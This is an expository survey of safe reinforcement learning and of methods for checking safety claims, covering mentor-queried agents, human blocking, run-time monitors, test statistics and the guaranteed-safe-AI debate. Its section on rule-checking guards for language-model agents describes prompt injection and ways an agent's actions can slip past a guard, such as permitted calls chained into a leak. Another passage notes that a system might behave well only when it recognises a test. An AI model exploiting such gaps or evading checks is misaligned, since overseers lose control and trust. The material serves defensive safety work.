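### How many questions the agent has to ask

The agents that Plaut and colleagues study apply the mentor's answers to similar situations, so they don't need a list of possible worlds. For example, 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray usually carry about the same cancer risk. Copying the mentor's action from one situation to another at distance r adds at most L · r to the chance of a catastrophe, where L is a constant.

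Plaut and colleagues proved in their 2024 paper that such an agent may have to keep asking. They constructed a world in which situations are points on a line, divided into many short sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and the agent can't use the answer for one section to predict the next. Suppose the agent faces a million situations spread over 10,000 sections, asks 1,000 questions, and L is 1. It has to guess in at least 9,000 sections and is wrong about half the time, so it makes about 450,000 wrong guesses. Each one causes a catastrophe with a probability of only about 1 in 40,000, but the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is about 1 in 77,000. A mentor who knew the right action for each section would never cause a catastrophe.

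If the agent knows that the mentor's policy comes from a simple enough class, it can use the mentor's answers to predict what the mentor would do. Before it acts on a prediction, it checks whether the mentor has already taken the same action in a sufficiently similar situation. If not, it asks the mentor. The predictions keep mistakes rare, and the similarity check limits the harm each mistake can do.

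In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended this to agents that also have to earn reward in a world with traps, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts from the same state, so the agent gets no credit for doing its best inside a trap. After T steps, both the total regret and the number of questions are at most of the order of

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. The formula leaves out constants and, for regret, a logarithmic factor.

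Both rates per step fall towards zero, but much more slowly when n is large. With n = 1 and a million steps, the formula gives about 32,000 questions, or 3% of steps. With n = 10, it gives about 530,000, or 53%, and the rate would fall to 1% only after 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the bounds are barely useful when n is large, and suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start so that it needs to ask fewer questions.

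They also say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It needs a perfect measure of how similar two situations are, because a robot that mistakes the canal ramp for an ordinary one won't ask about it. Recognising unfamiliar situations reliably is a major unsolved problem.

### Letting a person block dangerous actions

An agent that decides for itself when to ask for help can fail to ask when it should. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) instead have a person watch the agent and block any action that would cause a catastrophe. They used this method with agents that learned to play Atari games. After a person had overseen an agent for four hours, a second program learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking.

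When the catastrophes were simple to recognise, the method prevented all of them without affecting what the agent learned. An ordinary agent kept causing catastrophes because of *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it learns new things. Penalties alone may therefore not stop an agent from repeating a mistake it has already been penalised for.

The main problem is the amount of human work the method requires, and Saunders and colleagues conclude that it would not scale to harder environments. If an agent acted once a second and needed 10 million steps of supervised training, somebody would have to watch it for about 116 days without a break. The imitating program reduces this work, but it can miss dangers that never came up while the person was watching.

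Robotics researchers are still trying to reduce the work of supervising robots. *UniIntervene++* (2026) notes that in most systems a person has to watch the robot, decide when to step in and choose the correction. It gives these jobs to a second agent that learns alongside the first, and keeps the person as a backup.

The table compares the methods.

| Method | What the mentor must do | What else the designer assumes | Guarantee | Questions |
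|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentee | Explore safely | The true world and the mentor's policy are among the hypotheses | Eventually earns at least as much as the mentor would from the agent's position | Rate falls to zero, with no known speed |
| Pessimistic agent | Avoid causing the catastrophe | As for Mentee, and the models can detect the event | As for Mentee, and probably never causes a given new event by itself | Rate falls to zero, with no known speed |
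| Kosoy | Never enter a trap, and sometimes take the best action | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Low regret compared with the best policy | About H^(1/4) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | Act safely | Similar situations are similarly safe; the mentor's policy is learnable | Avoids catastrophe nearly as well as the mentor | About T^((4n + 1)/(4n + 2)) |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | Act safely and earn reward | As in 2024 | Earns nearly as much as the mentor from the same start | About T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2)) |
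| Saunders and colleagues | Recognise every dangerous action in time | The program can learn to imitate the person | None | Constant supervision at first |

### Does the mentor know what is safe?

These methods all learn about danger from the mentor, but they don't all require the mentor to have the same knowledge. Saunders and colleagues' method needs a person who can recognise a dangerous action when the agent proposes it. The others need a mentor who acts safely, which may be easier. A driver can avoid accidents for decades through habit without being able to tell which of a robot's unfamiliar manoeuvres would cause one.

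Cohen and colleagues think that blocking is the better method where the mentor can recognise danger, because it interferes with the agent as little as possible. They doubt that mentors can realistically do this in complex environments. Some dangerous sequences of actions are so long and unusual that a person would never carry them out or recognise them as dangerous. The pessimistic agent has an advantage here because it avoids actions that are new, without anyone having to recognise the danger.

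A mentor who acts safely in familiar situations may be unsafe in the ones the agent creates. For example, a pilot who would never enter a steep dive may not know how to get out of one. Kosoy's definition covers this by requiring the mentor to act safely in every state, which is hard for a person to do. The proofs also assume that the mentor answers in time for the agent to avoid a trap.

Small flaws in the mentor matter too, because Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that the agent will be nearly as safe as the mentor. If a mentor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, the chance of at least one catastrophe over 10,000 steps is 63%, and an agent with the same risk would still meet the guarantee. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes uses need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that without one it may be better not to use the agent.

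The hardest case is a trap that the mentor doesn't know about either. If nobody has ever driven down the ramp, the mentor faces the same choice as the robot. If the mentor stays away, the robot never learns from the mentor whether there is a short cut, and if the best route goes that way, Kosoy's assumption that the mentor sometimes takes the best action is false. The mentor might instead try the ramp and end up in the canal, which would violate the assumption that the mentor never enters traps. Asking for help only gives the robot knowledge that somebody already has.

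Plaut and colleagues suggest that an agent without a mentor might learn from experiences that are bad but not fatal, just as a person who has had serious food poisoning becomes more careful about food. Cohen and colleagues give a similar example of parents who let a child risk a broken arm but not a broken neck, so that the child learns which unknown things to leave alone. Neither paper turns this idea into an algorithm, and the approach would help only with traps that resemble some mistake the agent has survived.

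## Checking whether a safety claim holds

Before a system goes into use, somebody has to judge whether a claim such as "the robot never drives over the kerb" holds, usually from a proof or a record of tests. Engineers call the complete argument for such a claim a *safety case*. *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?* (Bragg and Habli, 2018) outlines one for learning systems. Its main claim, that the system is acceptably safe, is meaningful only once the designer has defined the system, its environment and what counts as acceptable. Four further claims support it: the system is safe now, it stays safe when learning changes its behaviour, it can move safely into a fail-safe state, and that state is itself safe. The outline does not specify what evidence would establish each of these claims.

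### Six questions to ask in order

1. What is forbidden? Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez (2024), in *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that researchers use "safe" for four different things: performing consistently, staying within constraints, pursuing the right objective and accepting human intervention. A proof that a robot stays off the road covers only the second.
2. What does the claim assume about the world? A reviewer should list every number in the world model, such as the longest possible slip, and ask who measured it and under what conditions.
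3. Does the claim cover training? If the agent keeps learning after the tests, their results describe a policy that it no longer follows.
4. What happens when no permitted action exists? This cannot occur inside a correctly computed safe region, but a wrong model can let the agent leave the region, and a program can fail to find an action that exists. The designer should name a specific fallback. A cart can stop, but a drone that switches off its motors falls.
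5. How do sensing errors enter? At speed 3 on the slippery floor, the braking cart needs 5 cells. If its distance sensor can be wrong by one cell, a reading of 5 could mean 4, so the limits have to require a reading of 6. Krasowski and colleagues point out that somebody also has to verify that the perception system stays within its stated error.
6. How much performance do the limits cost? A reviewer should compare the agent with an unrestricted one and with a policy that does nothing. Bragg and Habli add that excessive constraints can make a system less safe overall, as when a car stops in the middle of a motorway.

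The second question is usually the hardest, because a wrong assumption can go unnoticed until something breaks.

### A cart with a wrong limit

Suppose the cart's limits assume that it slips at most one extra cell per moving step, but it actually slips two. The cart is 5 cells from the edge at speed 3. Under the assumption, it has exactly enough room to stop, and the limits permit braking.

| Step | Farthest it should move | Cells it moves | Cells left | Speed |
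|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 5 | 3 |
| 1: brake | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2: brake | 2 | 3 | −2 | 1 |

The cart goes over the edge on the second step. With two cells of slip, it would have needed 7 cells of room at speed 3. The proof contains no mistake, the shield worked as designed, and its records contain only permitted actions.

Starting farther away doesn't necessarily help, because the limits let the cart use up the extra distance. For example, with 9 cells left and a speed of 3, the cart is allowed to hold its speed. It then moves 5 cells and has 4 left, which is again too few.

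### Testing the model against the real system

Engineers can look for such errors by comparing the model's predictions with measurements. A model is *reachset conformant* if the set of outcomes it predicts contains everything the real system can do, at every time step and in every possible test case. According to *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024), this condition is necessary and sufficient for transferring safety properties from the model to the system.

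Engineers cannot check the full condition, because they know a physical system only through measurements. *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) therefore uses a version that they can check. The model passes if every measurement from a series of tests lies inside the predicted set.

A model that predicts anything can happen would fit any data, but it would also make every action look dangerous. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) therefore look for the smallest predicted sets that still contain all the data. They begin with an ordinary model that predicts a single outcome, add bounded uncertainty, and calibrate its size from measurements. They demonstrated the method on a test bench for car brakes, including a hydraulic unit that they modelled from its inputs and outputs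 alone. If a supplier changes a part, engineers can enlarge the uncertainty immediately and calibrate it again when they have new measurements.

Passing a test is weak evidence about rare events. If the cart slips two cells on 1% of moving steps, there is a 37% chance that a test with 100 moving steps will include no such slip.

In tests, the system also has to behave much as it will with its limits switched on. In simulations for *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026), stricter limits made a quadcopter stop more often and more sharply. The model used to predict its motion left out damping, which matters most when speed changes sharply, so the stricter limits made the predictions worse. Measurements from gentle flights would have understated the error.

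### Monitors that detect a wrong model

A *run-time monitor* continues the comparison while the system is in use. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) gives a learning agent two monitors, which a theorem prover derives from a verified model. The controller monitor allows only actions that the safety proof covers. The model monitor checks whether the latest change in the world fits the model's equations. Fulton and Platzer prove that the agent stays safe while it learns, as long as the model is accurate.

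Once the model monitor detects a mismatch, the proof no longer justifies the restrictions, so the agent may take any action. A reviewer asking the fourth question should therefore find out what the agent does after a mismatch.

Fulton and Platzer tested this with a simulated car that follows another. The simulation had a 5% chance of shifting the cars' relative position by two units, which the model didn't allow for. After training, between 3 and 7 of 12,848 starting positions led to a crash, compared with more than 10,500 for ordinary Q-learning. When the chance of a shift was 50%, 41 did. This fell to 34 when the agent was also rewarded for returning to situations that fit the model.

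With an accurate model and 100,000 training steps, the restricted car never crashed, but it lost the car ahead from 96% of starting positions. The unrestricted car crashed from 82% of them, so the simple learning algorithm probably explains much of the poor performance.

*Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) starts with several candidate models instead of one. The agent takes only actions that are safe under all of them and discards any model that an observation contradicts. As models are ruled out, the agent has more actions to choose from, so it can also choose safe actions that help it tell the remaining models apart. The agent stays safe if at least one candidate is accurate. In a similar car-following task with an unknown error in the acceleration, the new method had no crashes in 1,000 training episodes, compared with 204 for the earlier method.

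The guarantee no longer holds if every candidate model is wrong. Some candidates are also impossible to rule out. For example, observing small slips can never disprove the model "the cart slips at most three cells", so an agent with that model on its list would stay cautious forever. The method works best when candidates make precise predictions, as when each assumes a specific value for a fixed but unknown braking strength.

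### What a monitor notices too late

A controller monitor can replace a bad action before it takes effect, but a model monitor can detect a mismatch between the model and the world only after the world has changed. Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, give the example of a car controller that has to measure the change in speed before it can estimate how far the acceleration differed from the command. The car cannot then stop and undo the error, as ordinary software often can.

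The cart's monitor would raise the alarm after the first step, because the cart moved 4 cells when the model allowed 3. The cart would then be 1 cell from the edge at speed 2, and it needs 3 cells to stop. If it had started 7 cells from the edge, it would have had 3 cells left when the alarm was raised, just enough to stop. A monitor therefore prevents this type of accident only if the limits leave room for the first deviation from the model, and the designer has to decide in advance how large that deviation could be.

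Monitors can also miss gradual changes. Suppose an aircraft measures the speed of another, which is constant in the model, with a sensor that can be wrong by 0.1. The sensor reads 0.5, then 0.65, then 0.8. Each reading differs from the one before by 0.15, and opposite sensor errors could produce a difference of up to 0.2, so a monitor that compares only neighbouring readings raises no alarm. But the true speed must have been between 0.4 and 0.6 at the first reading and between 0.7 and 0.9 at the third, so it cannot have been constant. Mitsch and Platzer's improved monitor keeps a running range of possible values and would detect this at the third reading. Their proofs still assume that the sensor's error never exceeds its stated limit.

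A physical experiment in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems* (2017) shows how much monitoring the model can help. A quadrotor was learning to follow a path up and down when the researchers switched on a fan that its model did not include. Without the monitor, the quadrotor hit the ground repeatedly. With the monitor, it detected the airflow near the floor, and a safety controller kept it away from there for the rest of the experiment. The airflow grew stronger towards the ground, so the quadrotor met a weak version first, which might not happen with a sudden gust.

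*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) describes this reaction as fast but overly conservative, because the quadrotor retreated to a small part of its safe region instead of calculating a new safe region. Calculating a new region took 2.6 seconds on average with the original method and 0.13 seconds with the improved one. A quadrotor flying at 2 metres per second would travel 5.2 metres during the slower calculation and about 0.26 metres during the faster one.

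### What test runs can show

If a system fails on a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If the true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 independent runs would be about 5%. So 3,000 runs without a failure put the failure rate below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, which still allows ten failures in 10,000 runs. In general, n runs without a failure rule out rates above roughly 3/n at this confidence level. A hundred such runs rule out only rates above 3%, and showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million.

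Zhou and colleagues reported no failures in 100 experiments with their cart, which is compatible with a failure rate of up to 3% at 95% confidence. Their two failures in 100 experiments with the quadrotor are compatible with a rate of up to 6%.

Safety claims about cars are even harder to check because fatal accidents are rare. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated that autonomous cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their fatality rate is as low as that of human drivers in the United States.

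These calculations assume that the test runs resemble later use and that nobody changes the system in between. If engineers find a failure, fix it and continue, the earlier runs no longer count towards the total. More simulated runs make the estimate more precise only for the simulator. *MADR* (2025), for example, tested a quadrotor controller on 100,000 simulated flights in disturbances such as wind, and 98.9% were safe. Random variation in that figure is less than a tenth of a percentage point, but differences between simulated and real wind could change it by much more.

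Testing an assumption directly can be more informative than waiting for accidents. Suppose the cart makes 50 moving steps per run, so 3,000 runs contain 150,000 steps. If it never slips two cells in those steps, such slips probably occur on fewer than 0.002% of steps. If only one step in a hundred is close enough to the edge for a long slip to cause a fall, and long slips are no more common there than elsewhere, the cart would fall for this reason on fewer than about 0.001% of runs, which is a hundredth of the limit from counting falls.

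### A quadrotor in bounded wind

Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark includes the strongest kind of safety claim, that the restricted quadrotor never leaves its safe region in bounded wind. It is clear what is forbidden, and the claim covers training. If the program finds no permitted action, a fail-safe controller can take over. The limits reduce performance only slightly because the task already rewards safe flying.

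The assumptions are the weaker part. The model uses a linear approximation of the quadrotor's motion around hovering, and the simulator drew the wind from the same range the researchers used to calculate the safe region. The absence of violations therefore confirms that the program follows the theory, but the simulation could not have shown whether real wind is stronger than that range. The guarantee also requires the quadrotor's position and speed to be known within stated limits, which is easy in a simulator. Anyone flying it outdoors would have to measure the wind at the site, test the model against real flights and decide what the quadrotor should do when a gust exceeds the assumed range.

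A modest error in the model does not always cause a failure. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a simulated pendulum had only 70% of the mass that its shield assumed. The shield intervened on about 30% of steps and made the controller act more often, but the pendulum stayed stable in all 100 episodes. A quadrotor with a wider safety margin, 9 degrees instead of 1.9, hardly needed its shield when its mass was wrong. This suggests that a reviewer should ask for the number of interventions as well as failures, because a sudden rise in interventions can be an early sign that the model is wrong.

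Systems that adjust their margins in flight need a different check. *Neural Barriers* (2026) describes a 38-gram quadrotor that must stay at least 1 metre from the centre of each obstacle while fans blow air at 7.62 metres per second. The quadrotor sets its margin from about the last second of data, and one version collects 4.2 seconds of data before it starts to retrain its model. A reviewer would want to know what protects the quadrotor during those first 4.2 seconds and whether a gust can do harm before the margin adjusts.

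### A language-model agent with written rules

Language-model agents act through tools, for example by running code, sending email or moving money. A program can check each tool call against written rules before the call takes effect, much as a shield checks a robot's actions. Safe RLHF instead trains the model to give fewer harmful answers.

In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) propose a small language for such rules. Each rule names an event that triggers it, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking a person. For example, a rule could require approval for any payment to an unknown account. In tests, the rules prevented more than 90% of unsafe runs by code-writing agents and all hazardous actions by simulated household robots. They also made simulated cars obey the traffic laws that the rules covered, and the checks took milliseconds.

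*ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) uses a second language-model agent as the guard. It extracts rules from policy documents, finds the ones relevant to a proposed action and checks the action against them using tools and program code. On the researchers' own test set of about 3,000 instructions and action sequences, many from deliberate attacks on web agents, the guard recognised 90.1% of rule violations. If it had an independent 10% chance of missing each violation, an attacker with ten attempts would get at least one past it about 65% of the time.

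The six questions show where these claims are weaker than the quadrotor's:

1. The rules forbid particular calls, such as deleting a folder, while the designer cares about outcomes, such as losing a customer's data. Any harm that nobody wrote a rule for is allowed. When the AgentSpec researchers had OpenAI's o1, an older model, write the rules, these caught 71% of the hazards for household robots and prevented illegal driving in five of eight scenarios.
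2. Most rules check one call at a time, without a world model that predicts what could follow. An agent could copy a confidential file to a shared folder and later publish the folder, with each call permitted. It is the same mistake as letting the cart accelerate because it is still on the platform.
3. The check works during training as well as afterwards, provided that every call passes through it. An agent that can run arbitrary code may be able to act without making a call that the rules recognise.
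4. Stopping is usually a safe fallback, but an agent that stops halfway through moving a database could leave it unusable.
5. The guard has to work out what a call will do. A harmless-looking command can run a harmful script, and a guard that is itself a language model can misread a situation or fall for the same trick as the agent.
6. The limits cost some performance. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) studies a stricter system that controls which data can reach which tools. It protects against *prompt injection*, in which text on a web page or in an email contains instructions meant to hijack the agent. It completed 77% of tasks with a security guarantee, compared with 84% for an unprotected agent.

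*Pro2Guard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) addresses the second problem. It is a probabilistic shield that uses a model learned from past runs to estimate how likely each type of situation is to lead to a violation, and it intervenes when that probability is too high. With a cautious threshold, it intervened early on up to 93.6% of unsafe household tasks. Its predictions depend on future tasks resembling the recorded ones, which is doubtful when people can ask the agent to do almost anything.

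Rule checks are still worth using because they take little compute and leave a record. An exact rule such as "never delete this folder" also holds whatever the model was persuaded to do, as long as the agent has no way around the check. But the test results are success rates on particular sets of tasks, so they don't guarantee how an agent will behave overall.

### The dispute over guaranteed safe AI

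Some researchers want to extend proofs of safety to AI in general. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio, Russell, Tegmark and colleagues, 2024) proposes a framework with three parts. A world model describes how the AI affects its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification under the model. A shield for a robot has the same three parts. The framework also allows probabilistic models and proofs that the risk stays below a limit.

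Supporters of formal proof argue that testing cannot be enough for very capable systems. A failure may do too much harm for developers to learn by trial and error, and 3,000 successful runs don't rule out a failure rate of 0.1%. A capable system might also behave well only when it recognises a test, whereas a proof about its permitted actions doesn't depend on its motives.

Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) argues that because proofs are about symbols, they can give strong guarantees about a program but only approximate ones about its effects in the physical world, where the dangers are. Dickson also argues that the threats people worry about most are far too complex to model in enough detail. For example, proving that an AI's advice could never help anyone make a dangerous virus would require reliable models of biology and of what people do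 with advice. Zac Hatfield-Dodds of Anthropic also criticised the approach in a talk, *Formal Verification is Overrated*.

Nora Ammann, who co-wrote the proposal, replied in *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025) that its guarantees are relative to a model, as they are in other fields of engineering, and don't promise certainty about the physical world. She added that the model can include uncertainty, and that developers can start with limited uses in which the model and the specification are manageable.

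Both sides accept that a safety proof applies to a real system only to the extent that its model of that system is adequate. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) makes the same point about ordinary machines. The two sides disagree about whether anyone can build an adequate model for a general-purpose AI.

The practical objection that formal proofs take experts too much time to write has become weaker, because AI systems have become much better at writing them since 2024. But making proofs easier to write would not have prevented the cart's failure, since its proof was already correct.

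Recent work on conformance makes complex systems somewhat easier to check. Lützow and colleagues prove that if each part of a system has a conformant model, connecting those models in series, in parallel or in feedback loops gives a conformant model of the whole. For five parts with four versions each, engineers would have to analyse 20 models of parts instead of 1,024 complete systems. The statistical guarantees also carry over to the whole, although the chances of error can add up. If ten parts each have a 1% chance of exceeding their predicted range, the simplest upper bound on the chance of this happening for the whole system is 10%.

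That result comes with a demonstration on car brakes, where engineers can measure every input and output. A general AI also affects people, and nobody has a conformant model of how a person will respond to a persuasive message. A model that allowed for every possible response would be conformant, but almost any message could lead to harm under that model, so the AI could say very little.

A wrong model is more dangerous with a capable AI than with a cart on a slippery floor, because training can teach the AI to exploit errors in the model that tests of ordinary behaviour never reach. Monitors help only if there is still time to recover after the first mismatch between the model's predictions and what happens.

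The case for guaranteed safety is currently strongest for AI whose effects on the world are narrow and measurable, such as a controller for a power grid or a braking system. For a general-purpose agent, supporters of guaranteed safety have not yet shown a world model that is both cautious enough to be true and precise enough to let the agent do useful work.
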